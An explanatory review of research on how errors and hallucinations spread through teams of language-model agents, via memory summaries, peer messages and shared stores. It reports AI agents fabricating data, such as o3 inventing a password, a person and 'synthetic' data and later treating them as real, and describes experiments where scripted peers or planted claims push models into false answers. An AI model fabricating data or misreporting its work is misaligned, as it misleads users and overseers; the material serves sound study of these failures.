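# How hallucinations and errors spread through populations of language-model agents

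## Agent populations and what counts as a spreading error

A language model takes in text and produces more text, and it retains nothing between calls. A language-model agent is a model run in a loop by surrounding software, which assembles the model's instructions and working material, passes its output to tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, collects the results and calls the model again. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this as a model plus a "harness", meaning the surrounding code. The harness matters for errors because it determines which earlier text the model sees again.

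When several agents work on the same task or website, one agent's text becomes the material another works from. That is the point of using a team, since the second agent doesn't have to redo the first one's work, but it also means one agent's mistake can end up in every agent's work.

### From small teams to simulated societies

Controlled studies of error spread mostly use small teams. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three agents, some of which had read a false passage. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular software frameworks for agent teams, with three or four agents in each. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used six agents, one of which was instructed to promote a falsehood. Some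 of their runs used up to ten agents.

Simulations of human societies have used much larger populations. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) put 25 agents in a small simulated town, where each kept a written record of its experiences. *Project Sid* (2024), by the company Altera.AL, placed between 10 and more than 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft, where they took up specialised roles and passed on cultural and religious ideas. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a social-media platform that can hold a million agents, though its experiments on scale used hundreds to tens of thousands.

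Researchers designed these simulations mainly to reproduce human group behaviour, such as herding and the spread of news, not to check each agent's statements against the facts round by round. The closest measurements of error spread therefore come from small teams of agents, and claims about thousands of agents often involve some extrapolation.

### Three routes for one wrong date

Suppose six agents are preparing a grant application. One of them, the reader, goes through the funder's long call for proposals and writes down the closing date as 14 March instead of 4 March.

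Private memory carries the slip into later rounds. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the harness condenses each round of work into a short note. The note keeps "14 March" but leaves out the call. Five rounds later the reader needs the date again and takes it from the note. It is the same agent, but it might as well be a different one, because the note is its only record of what it saw earlier. *Project Sid* describes an agent playing a villager that says it is eating a bagel when it has no food. The answer enters its later prompts, and the agent stops looking for a meal.

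An error can spread from one agent to another through direct messages. For example, the reader agent wrongly tells the planner agent that the team has until 14 March, and the planner builds a schedule backwards from that date.

A shared environment carries the error to agents that the reader and the planner never contact. The planner saves the schedule in the team's folder. The budget agent, which exchanges no messages with either of them, searches the folder for "deadline" and finds it. Websites, message boards and code repositories work the same way, and what an agent leaves there stays available after the agent stops running. Write-back means publishing accepted claims to a shared store, where other agents find them as evidence. It can return an error to the agent that made it. If the reader later searches the folder, it finds the planner's schedule, which looks like a second source for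 14 March but repeats the reader's own mistake.

Yu, Wang and colleagues included all three routes in one experiment. In each round, an agent received a claim, its neighbours' messages from the previous round, the top three search results from a simulated web, and a summary of its own past rounds. It then accepted the claim, rejected it or reported uncertainty, and updated its private summary. An agent that accepted the claim also published a supporting article, which other agents could find from the next round on.

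### Errors, adoption and false consensus

The reader's error is usually called a hallucination, which is a statement a model produces that is false or has no support in the evidence it was given. A statement can have one of these faults without the other, so Xie and colleagues, who follow one minimal false claim at a time, distinguish two kinds of error. A factuality error contradicts the facts of the world or of the task, as established by an outside reference such as an answer key or a verified tool output. A faithfulness error is a claim that the agent's own instructions, messages or documents do not support, and the label applies only when the agent had such evidence.

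The reader's "14 March" is both a factuality error and a faithfulness error, because the date is wrong and differs from the one in the call the reader was given. If the planner never saw the call, its "14 March" is only a factuality error, because the message it received supports the date. So an error can stop being a faithfulness error the first time another agent repeats it. A checker that compared each agent's output with that agent's inputs would flag the reader but not the later agents that repeated the date. An output can also be true but unfaithful, as the reader's note would be if the funder had moved the deadline to 14 March without updating the call.

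An agent adopts a claim when it asserts the claim or relies on it, rather than merely repeating it. Xie and colleagues count a claim as adopted if the output logically entails it, or if the output's conclusion or action would fail were the claim removed or negated. The second test catches cases that a word search would miss. If the budget agent schedules a final check for 10 March, it has adopted the wrong deadline of 14 March without writing it down. A reviewer that writes "the schedule has 14 March but the call has 4 March" has repeated the wrong date without adopting it.

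Measurements can confuse repeating a false claim with endorsing it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored a study in which three agents planned a trip and the experimenters gave the booking agent a wrong destination. It found that the automatic judge had marked agents as hallucinating when they were reporting a teammate's error. In a controlled comparison, *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) found that recirculated text contained more complete false claims but endorsed them less often. Xie and colleagues excluded explicit rejections from their adoption counts, but they calibrated their mathematical model by counting any output that contained a random codeword, which measures repetition.

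Error coverage, written S(t), is the share of agents that have adopted a given false claim at time t. If three of the six agents (the reader, the planner and the budget agent) have adopted the wrong date, S(t) is 0.5. Xie and colleagues define it as the average of each agent's probability of having adopted the claim, and they estimate those probabilities from repeated runs.

That averaging can hide how much acceptance varied from claim to claim. In the experiment by Yu, Wang and colleagues, five agents had no instruction to favour the false claim. When all of them ran on the model Qwen3-8B and every agent could message every other, those five ended up accepting planted claims 84.4% of the time. All five accepted 81.7% of the claims, while the remaining claims had an average acceptance rate of about one in seven.

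False consensus occurs when error coverage stays above a set level for several rounds. Requiring several rounds excludes brief fluctuations. If the level is 0.6 and the period is three rounds, the grant team reaches false consensus once a fourth agent adopts 14 March and none of the four drops it for three rounds, whatever the reviewer writes. Researchers choose the level and the period, so rates of false consensus from two studies are comparable only if they use the same values.

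High coverage also does not prove that an error spread. If the funder had misprinted the date and all six agents had read the same call, S(t) would be 1 with no agent influencing any other. This is a common-cause error, the same mistake made separately by many agents because they share a model, a prompt or a source. To distinguish it from an error that spread between agents, a researcher needs to know what each agent saw and when.

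### How often, how readily, how long

Researchers who study spreading errors look at how often errors arise, how readily they pass from one agent to the next, and how long they last once adopted. A single figure often mixes the three. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had agents revise one another's answers in chains, and the hallucination score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the third. This is a net change, because a later agent can correct some inherited errors and add new ones. The same fall could come from many corrections partly offset by many new errors, or from a few of each.

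Becker and colleagues measured each step separately. An agent that had read a false passage stated the intended wrong answer at its first turn in only 30–64% of debates, so exposure did not always bring the error into the discussion. Peers that disagreed with this agent switched to its answer no more often than they switched to any other dissenter's. However, the misinformed agent disagreed with 50–93% of its peers, compared with 7–39% for an uninformed agent. The false passage therefore did not make its reader unusually persuasive, although anyone who had counted only the wrong final answers would probably have concluded that it did.

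How long agents keep accepting a claim also needs its own test. Yu, Wang and colleagues silenced the agent promoting a claim halfway through ten rounds, but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. In both models they tried, acceptance at the end was within 0.8 percentage points of its level when the agent was silenced. A count of the agents that had accepted the claim by round five could not have shown that acceptance would last. Mathematical treatments therefore separate the transmission probability β, the chance that one agent holding a false claim causes a given recipient to adopt it in one round, from the recovery rate δ, the chance per round that an agent drops it.

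### Planted and spontaneous errors

Many of these figures come from errors that experimenters planted. A seed is the first instance of an error in a population, whether planted or spontaneous. Xie and colleagues prefer planted seeds because hallucinations and stale information appear sporadically, which makes them hard to measure consistently. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data-source migration in the first agent's instructions and tracked where it spread. Because each run starts with the same error, differences between runs reflect the team's structure more than which error happened to occur.

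Planting errors also makes a controlled comparison possible. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran each task twice under matched conditions, once with the planted error and once without, and scored the difference at every agent's input and output. They gave the error either to all agents reading a shared input or to a single agent, to distinguish errors with a common cause from errors that spread between agents. The 540 false claims in the experiment by Yu, Wang and colleagues concern made-up entities, and the team checked that none of the 1,618 background pages mentioned those entities. Any support an agent found for a claim therefore had to come from inside the experiment.

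A planted error may not behave like a natural one. Planting also cannot show how often errors arise, since the experimenter sets that rate. The measured transmission rate depends partly on how the planted error is worded. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim with no framing, it reached the final product in almost no runs in most settings. When they presented the same sort of claim as company policy, it got through in 85–100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. The choice of errors also affects the results. Becker and colleagues used in their debates only passages that two judging models had confirmed as misleading, and on two of their three tasks these cut a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the unconfirmed ones. They state that their results concern the most effective misinformation.

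The overall direction of the bias is less clear. An error planted in an agent's instructions carries an authority that the agent's own mistakes lack, which should make planted errors spread more. But if one copy of a model makes a mistake unprompted, other copies may judge it correct, and natural errors would then spread more easily than planted ones.

Few studies directly compare planted errors with naturally occurring ones, and those studies are small. *DataTrace* (2026) compared planted faults in data-processing pipelines with ten real incidents. Almost all the real faults were logic errors that raised no alarm. The two sets shared no fault types, although the ranking of the models tested held across both. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) collected 30 runs with no planted errors, of which 11 failed. Its behavioural monitors caught one of the three fabricated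 figures and ranked the failed runs no better than chance. These samples are too small to settle much, but they give reason to doubt that a safeguard proven on planted errors will work on naturally occurring ones.

In studies of spontaneous errors, by contrast, researchers must first find where the error began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of agent teams from start to finish. The fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of the 88 runs that also had human labels, the model placed the origin before the step that the human labellers had marked as decisive, though the labellers were looking for the step whose correction would have saved the run. In 72% of the failed runs, evidence against the error was on record before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. Every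 run in the sample had failed, so the figures cannot show how many spontaneous errors agents notice and repair.

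## How a false belief starts and settles in one agent's memory

An agent may overlook evidence against its own mistake because it seldom rereads everything it has done. On a long task, it works from notes in a five-step cycle: it observes something (such as a web page or a program's output), summarises it, stores the summary, retrieves the summary when a later task seems to call for it, and acts on it. The action produces new observations, which restart the cycle. An error can enter at any step, and later steps tend to make it look better supported than it was.

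The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents built on different companies' models pursue open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer, and they all share a group chat. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich's essay for the magazine Asterisk, describes how their memory works. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarises it and carries on with the shorter version, which goes into its instructions for the next session. An old memory may therefore have been summarised more than once.

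### Filling a gap with an invention

A false belief can start when an agent lacks something it needs and makes it up. OpenAI's model o3 did this repeatedly in the AI Village. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that o3, starting with an empty memory file, got stuck while setting up a Twitter account and proposed a made-up handle and password. When the task was to create a personal website, it invented a person called Alex Doe to put on it. Another time, it couldn't find the data it was looking for and wrote "synthetic" data instead.

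A placeholder is fairly harmless as long as the agent's notes label it as one. Tekofsky hypothesizes that o3 loses this label when it compresses its memory and then treats the invented details as real. Comparing the Village's models, Tekofsky found that o3 often invented data and later forgot it was fake, a habit the other agents didn't share. Tekofsky gives no counts, so the comparison is better evidence that o3 has this habit than that compression causes it.

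Early measurements found that agents with memories had low rates of invention. In the 2023 town simulation, which ran on GPT-3.5, researchers asked the agents whether they knew one another, and 6 of the 453 answers (1.3%) were hallucinations. Every agent that claimed to know about a party or an election candidate had heard of it in a recorded conversation. The agents seldom invented a whole experience, but they did embellish. One knew that a neighbour was running for mayor and added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Another said its neighbour Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*. The 1.3% doesn't include such embellishments because it covers only answers about who knew whom.

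### Summaries that keep the conclusion and lose the doubt

Within a session, Village agents often notice when something doesn't match what they thought they had done, and they check their action logs. Kozobarich writes that after several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion may survive. The memory file records that the agent resolved an issue or checked a document thoroughly, but not how it did so or what it was unsure about. The next session starts from that conclusion, and the agent may fill gaps in the story with plausible details.

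Better reasoning later on can't fully repair this loss, for a reason that *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets out formally. Let h be the agent's full history, meaning everything it has observed and done. An agent that could see all of h would believe that the world is in state s with probability P(s | h). An agent that summarises sees only a memory m written from that history, so its belief is P(s | m). The memory can't contain more information about the world than the history did. The belief it supports is an average over all the histories that could have produced the same note:

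P(s | m) = Σₕ P(s | h) · P(h | m)

Suppose one agent reads "14 March" clearly in a funder's call for proposals, while another guesses it from a blurred scan. Both write the note "deadline: 14 March". A later reader of either note can't tell whether the date was read clearly or guessed, so they should be less sure of it than the first agent was.

Models seem to base their confidence on the wording of the note. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave five models a false memory about an employee's computer access and had them grant or refuse requests. When the memory contained an unhedged statement that Alice was an admin, all five wrongly granted 81% of the requests. Adding that this was only what a user had stated made almost no difference for four of them. When the statement was hedged with "probably", two models wrongly granted none of the requests and the other three wrongly granted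 24–40%. So a hedge restrains a model, provided that it is still in the note when the model reads it.

Memory systems often drop the uncertainty in a claim when they store it. Kwon tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which extract facts from conversations. Both rewrote a tentative remark as a confident fact every time, whereas a store that kept each message word for word never did. The loss is less complete with more varied material. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which 55% of memory entries drawn from conversational hearsay lost the sign that the claim was uncertain or second-hand, compared with 7% of entries drawn from business email.

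Kwon's explanation is that a model told to shorten a text cuts whatever looks like mere phrasing, including hedges. To test this, Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms, one with the doubt in a bracketed aside and the other with the same doubt in a labelled "certainty" field. The model then compressed the notes in batches of eight, with a limit of 12 or 25 words for each batch. The doubt survived in 30.3% of the labelled notes and 14.4% of the bracketed ones on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 56.1% and 40.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Padding the aside with extra words didn't help. The absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary memory files because the compression was so severe. The gap between the two forms is more informative, since both faced the same limits.

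### Storing a guess and retrieving it as a fact

Most tests of memory systems score only the final answer, which can't show where an error began. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) checked each step separately in *HaluMem*. They generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 simulated users, marked about 15,000 facts that a system should remember, and ran the conversations through several commercial memory systems.

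On the shorter version of the conversations, the systems' stored memories were 32–62% accurate. Entries that matched one of the marked facts were 86–92% accurate, so most of the errors were in extra material the systems had stored. When a fact changed, the systems missed 37–94% of the updates, mainly because they had never stored the earlier version. GPT-4o then answered questions using the retrieved memories. It gave wrong or invented answers to 15–30% of the questions and left a further 18–35% unanswered because the memory was missing. These rates are much higher than the 1.3% from 2023, but the two aren't comparable as evidence that agents have got worse. The earlier figure counts answers to a simple question about acquaintances, while the later ones cover everything a system stored over more than a thousand turns of conversation.

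Chen and colleagues also planted false details that the assistant mentioned in passing and the user neither confirmed nor denied. The systems stored 19–55% of these as facts about the user. This is probably the closest measurement of how often an agent later treats its own guess as information. Once the guess is stored, the entry may not show that it came from the assistant.

Retrieval doesn't usually filter out such entries, because it selects for relevance. The software behind the 2023 town ranked memories by recency, importance and relevance, none of which depends on whether a memory is true. Retrieval can also return an incomplete account. One agent in the town recalled that it meant to discuss the election at a party, but not that anyone had told it about the party, so it wasn't sure the party existed. Memory can also contain contradictory entries. During a campaign of charity emails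 in the AI Village, Tekofsky found that one agent's memory contained both a charity's refusal and a claim of that charity's endorsement.

A memory that was correct when the agent stored it can become false later. *FACTWASH* (2026) notes that a stored memory remains after the conversation that could have corrected it is over. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon tested two memory products on sessions in which someone mentioned Alice's promotion to admin and she later lost that access. When the same session mentioned the loss, both products updated their entry, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the loss happened where the agent couldn't see it, both products kept the promotion as a plain fact with no sign of its age, and the agent wrongly granted 11 or 12 of the 16. The sample is small and the scenario artificial, but the failure requires neither an attacker nor a hallucination.

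### Actions that protect the belief

A false belief can also keep an agent from finding evidence against it. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stores the conclusion "API X failed" (an API is an interface through which one program uses another). The failure may have been temporary, but the note makes the agent less likely to try the API again, see that it works, and correct the note.

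Searching for evidence can also entrench a belief. Kozobarich recounts that Village agents once hallucinated a document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them it didn't exist, the agents instead trusted their logs, which recorded only that they had searched.

### Errors that make further errors more likely

Past mistakes can also lower the quality of an agent's later work, even on unrelated steps. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability that it completes t steps without a mistake is pᵗ. That probability falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, or about 69 steps when p is 0.99. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that real models do worse than this formula predicts. Qwen3-32B got the first step of a simple task right almost every time, but within 15 turns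 it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

The model had to keep a running total. It had a list of common words, each with a number. On each turn it was given a word and had to add that word's number to the total. To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying an old mistake forward couldn't lower accuracy.

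Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they also got worse as the errors increased.

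Reasoning before answering did fix the problem on this task. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Telling models to recheck their work was less effective. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, until the extra text filled their context window, and it made little difference to the Qwen3 thinking models. Hiding all but the most recent turns also helped, but this suits only tasks in which the older turns no longer matter.

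Newer reasoning models may therefore be much less prone to self-conditioning. But the running-total task gives the model everything it needs to recompute each step. If an agent's note wrongly gives a deadline of 14 March and the agent no longer has the funder's call, more reasoning will not reveal the mistake.

It is also unclear how common self-conditioning is in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). They caution that deciding whether a step in these tasks was correct is partly a matter of judgement.

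### Copying flawed experience

Many agents store finished tasks as worked examples and retrieve the most similar ones when a new task comes in. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents, running mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records by writing code, one predicted a safe path for a car, and one identified attacks in network traffic. The more a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This is useful when the stored output is correct, but the agent also tended to repeat stored errors and save the results as new examples.

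Each agent started with 100 to 180 examples. Using only these, the hospital agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly and the driving agent succeeded in 40.5% of cases. When the agents saved every task they finished, their memories grew more than tenfold. The hospital agent's score fell to 13.0% and the driving agent's to 32.5%, while the network agent's barely changed. Saving only the runs that matched a known correct answer raised the hospital and driving scores to 38.9% and 50.9%, so the size of the memory did not cause the drop.

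A further test on the driving agent suggested that the stored errors themselves were hurting its performance. Xiong and colleagues kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's own stored paths with the correct ones. An agent that saved everything fell further behind this corrected version as the run went on. The driving agent also tended to imitate retrieved examples when it ran on the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

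Some agents also store general rules that they have inferred from their past runs. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong rule could return after being deleted. The agent follows the rule, the record of that run contains the resulting mistakes, and the agent later infers the same rule again from the record. The paper also compares agents that discarded each rule after using it with agents that kept it for later tasks. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its rules and 26.7% when it kept them. Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate was 96.0% when it discarded its rules and 92.7% when it kept them. Keeping rules also hurt the two models on WebShop, by 12.3 and 6.7 percentage points respectively.

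These results show that stored rules can do damage, but not that wrong rules produce more wrong rules. Wang and colleagues have only correlational evidence for that. They classed a rule as harmful-looking if tasks that used it failed more often than other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, rules inferred from runs that had used such a rule were more likely to look harmful themselves. But a rule could also look harmful because the agent retrieved it for harder tasks.

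In a smaller experiment, Qwen3-Coder-Next received deliberately wrong rules for 30 tasks involving everyday apps. It solved 20% of the tasks, compared with 23% with no rules and 40% with correct ones. The wrong rules led to only about one fewer solved task than no rules, so in the short run the agent mainly lost the help that correct rules would have given.

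## When an agent accepts a false claim from its peers

An agent can get false beliefs from its teammates as well as from its own memory. Suppose the reviewer on the grant team vaguely remembers a deadline of 4 March but no longer has the funder's call for proposals. The planner mentions 14 March, and then the budget agent does too. The number of such messages needed to change the reviewer's answer depends on the claim, who makes it and the reviewer's instructions.

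### The adoption curve

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, directly measured how likely a model is to accept a claim. They gave the model a claim such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston", told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim, and asked for one word, ADOPT or DECLINE. They tested every number from 0 to 10. The remaining peers had "not weighed in", so none argued against the claim. A weather forecast suits this test because the model can't tell from its training whether the forecast is true, and changing the temperature makes it more or less plausible.

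The probability comes from the model's internal scores, so there was no need to ask each question many times. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a score for every word fragment that could come next. Let ℓ_A be the score for the first fragment of ADOPT and ℓ_D the score for the first fragment of DECLINE when k peers endorse the claim. The probability of adoption is then

p(k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ_A − ℓ_D))

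Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 for ADOPT gives about 0.88.

These probabilities form an S-shaped curve when plotted against k. The first few endorsements change the probability little, the next few raise it steeply, and further ones add little. The adoption threshold is the number of endorsing peers at which the curve crosses 0.5. Banerjee and Moghaddas interpolated between whole numbers, so a threshold can be fractional, such as 9.4 peers. If the curve never reached 0.5, they recorded the threshold as 11.

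On an S-shaped curve, the third or fourth endorsement can raise the probability of acceptance more than the first, which changes how a claim spreads through a population. This shape rules out the simpler explanation that each peer has the same independent chance of convincing the agent. In that case, the first endorsement would raise the probability most and each later one would add less.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) found the same pattern for opinions in an earlier experiment, *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*. They asked agents about topics such as green energy, reminded them of their previous answer and told them what share of their peers had answered the opposite. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o-mini switched when a minority did. Questions about values have no answer key, so this is evidence about changes of opinion,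 not factual errors.

### What moves the threshold

The main model accepted a plausible temperature once 3 peers endorsed it if they were professional meteorologists, and 9.4 if they were known for spreading rumours. Less plausible temperatures needed more support. On a second model, the threshold was 2.1 peers for a forecast of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C.

The agent's persona, the character described in its instructions, had an even larger effect. On the main model, an agent with a credulous persona accepted both plausible and implausible claims after one endorsement. With two sceptical personas, the agent never accepted either kind, even when all ten peers did. Plausibility mattered only with the standard persona, a reasonable person who listens to peers.

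The standard persona's instructions describe someone who tends to accept a claim once enough trusted peers have, unless it is clearly false. This nearly describes a threshold, so the curve partly measures how well the model follows instructions. The direction in which each factor moves the threshold is probably more reliable than the exact number of peers needed.

Banerjee and Moghaddas argue that plausibility, source and persona all act through one quantity, coherence, which is how well the new claim fits what the agent already believes. In support, they note that the model needed more peers to accept 22°C after being told that Boston was having a heat wave or a cold snap. They also measured thresholds for all 27 combinations of three claims, three sources and three personas. They put these in a table with a row for each claim and a column for each source-persona pairing, then subtracted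 each row's average. A single pattern explained 98% of the remaining variation, so the pairings that raised the threshold for one claim raised it for the other two in nearly the same proportions.

The 98% figure is less striking than it looks, because a table with three rows can contain at most three independent patterns, and a persona that keeps the threshold at one end of the scale would make the rows look alike anyway. A simpler statistical model that adds separate effects of claim, source and persona explained 92% of the variation in thresholds for the main language model and 80% for the second.

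Both models were small, with about 3 billion parameters in Qwen2.5-3B and about 7 billion in Mistral-7B, and both had to answer without reasoning first. Their thresholds can't be applied to the much larger models now used for most serious agent work.

### Larger models follow peers towards plausible answers

Tests on larger models mostly adapt a 1950s experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. He asked people to match lines by length after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and many gave that answer too.

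Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, ran a version of Asch's conformity experiment on six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked each model 100 times to fill a blank in a sentence, to see which words it favoured and how strongly. They then asked it to choose from options that included two competing words, first with no other participants and then after 1, 2, 5 or 10 invented participants had all picked the word it chose less often. They measured how much more often the model chose that word after the participants had picked it.

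When the participants picked a word that the model sometimes produced by itself, ten of them raised its share by an average of 49 percentage points. The rise was 30 points for a word the model had never produced but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for a word far from the favourite in meaning. A single participant raised the share of a word the model already used by 22 points, and going from five participants to ten made almost no further difference.

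So strong models do yield to peers, but mainly towards answers they already find plausible. If this carries over to facts, the reviewer who half remembers early March is more likely to be misled by "14 March" than by "14 August". Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model astray through a series of small, plausible steps, though they didn't test this. The sentences they used also have several acceptable completions, so a model that changed its word hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

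Questions with one right answer make it possible to measure how often peers cause errors. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Each model answered alone and then again after six scripted peers had given the same wrong answer. The conformity rate was the share of a model's initially correct answers that became wrong. It averaged 23.5% across the largest models in five families, with a low of 10.0% for Llama 3.1 405B and a high of 39.7% for Gemma 2 27B. The rate for Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, was 95.3%.

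Past experience with the peers made the five models less accurate, whether it led them to trust the peers or distrust them. The models lost 31.3% of their correct answers when peers who had been right in earlier rounds gave a wrong answer. The loss was larger, 47.2%, when peers who had been wrong earlier gave the right answer, even though the peers now agreed with what each model had answered alone.

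These models are old, and the rates probably include some noise, since a model whose answers vary from run to run would change a few correct answers to wrong ones even without peers. A more recent paper, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), found lower rates. It tested 12 openly downloadable models by showing them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when they had to reason before answering.

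Even arbitrary group labels changed these rates. When models were divided into blue and green groups and answered without reasoning, they followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.4% of the time and one from the other group 4.2% of the time. Adding one correct peer did little to reduce conformity. In Asch's experiments with people, one such ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, an ally from the same group as the wrong majority made no significant difference. When the majority shared the model's group and the ally didn't, conformity rose to 21.4%, averaged over several kinds of grouping. So a reviewer that still has the right date may not break a wrong consensus by stating it.

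Some of the conformity in such tests may be imitation of a famous result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) disguised Asch's line task and found no measurable conformity in any model tested. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B began to conform, while two Llama models still did not. Judging lines is very easy, though, so models that don't conform on this task may still do so on harder questions.

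### Invented evidence and collective false memory

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 4,838 questions, with peers supporting a false answer with made-up details. The share of questions that a model got right alone but wrong after discussion with ordinary peers was 15.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 27.4% for GPT-5 and 67.0% for the largest Qwen3 model. Larger models were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen3 family, the largest model was slightly more vulnerable overall than the smallest.

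Xu and colleagues also tested whether the false belief lasted. They summarised the discussion briefly, gave the model only that summary in a new conversation and asked again. The effect depended on the model. GPT-5's rate fell to 3.0%, so it had mostly gone along with the group without retaining the error. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell only slightly, from 53.3% to 49.4%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 61.7% to 85.1%.

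Peers with scripted roles were usually more persuasive. One introduced the error, one supplied details, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubt before agreeing. With this group, Claude 4 Sonnet lost 35.2% of its correct answers. The effect was strongest with six agents and then declined, and with nine or more the tested models made fewer errors than they did alone. Xu and colleagues think a large, well-coordinated group made the models suspicious. It is unclear how long these scripted errors last, because the reported figures are hard to reconcile. GPT-5's error rate after summarising was 39.3%, compared with 17.6% alone, yet it reportedly lost only 1.7% of its correct answers.

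### Teams in which nobody is lying

All of these peers were scripted to be wrong. In an ordinary team, agents are trying to help and one of them has read something false. Becker and colleagues studied this case in three-agent debates.

To find out whether the debate itself protects a team, they compared it with a vote among three separate runs of the same model that never saw one another's answers. The same number of runs had read the false passage in the vote as in the debate. Without this comparison, a debate could look robust merely because two agents with good information outnumber one without it.

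With one misinformed agent out of three, debate was never significantly better than a plain vote. On moral questions it was worse for all three models tested, by 7–12 percentage points when the debate ended with a vote. In a debate, the misinformed agent can persuade the others before they settle on an answer, whereas in a plain vote they outvote it.

Debate was more accurate than the vote when two or all three agents were misinformed. The gain was as much as 24 points when the debaters voted on the answer and 29 when the last speaker's answer decided, though one model didn't show this benefit on commonsense questions. Even with debate, three misinformed agents remained 16–45 points less accurate than a single agent that had never seen the false passage.

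Speaking order made a large difference. Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when that agent spoke last, and in 0–17% when it spoke first.

### Why more scepticism is not a general remedy

Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) illustrate why making agents trust one another less can backfire.

In one test, an agent made 10–15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using overlapping reports from four scouts who each described part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The agent could still work out who was lying, because false reports eventually contradicted honest ones. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

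The other experiment used what psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while individual agents held the facts that pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models only 17–36%. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' difficulty was in pooling the facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) had already reported consistent failures of this kind and introduced a set of 65 such tasks, some adapted from experiments on people.

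The same amount of scepticism can help with the scouts and hurt in the group. Suppose an agent's own information makes option A three times as likely to be right as option B, and then one peer reports a fact that favours B. If the agent believes such reports are correct with probability r, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds for B by r/(1 − r). With r = 0.9, the factor is 9, the odds become 3 to 1 for B, and the agent switches. With r = 0.7, the factor is about 2.3, A remains slightly more likely, and the agent stays with A. The lower trust prevents a mistake if the peer is a lying scout, but causes one if the peer is the only agent who holds the decisive fact.

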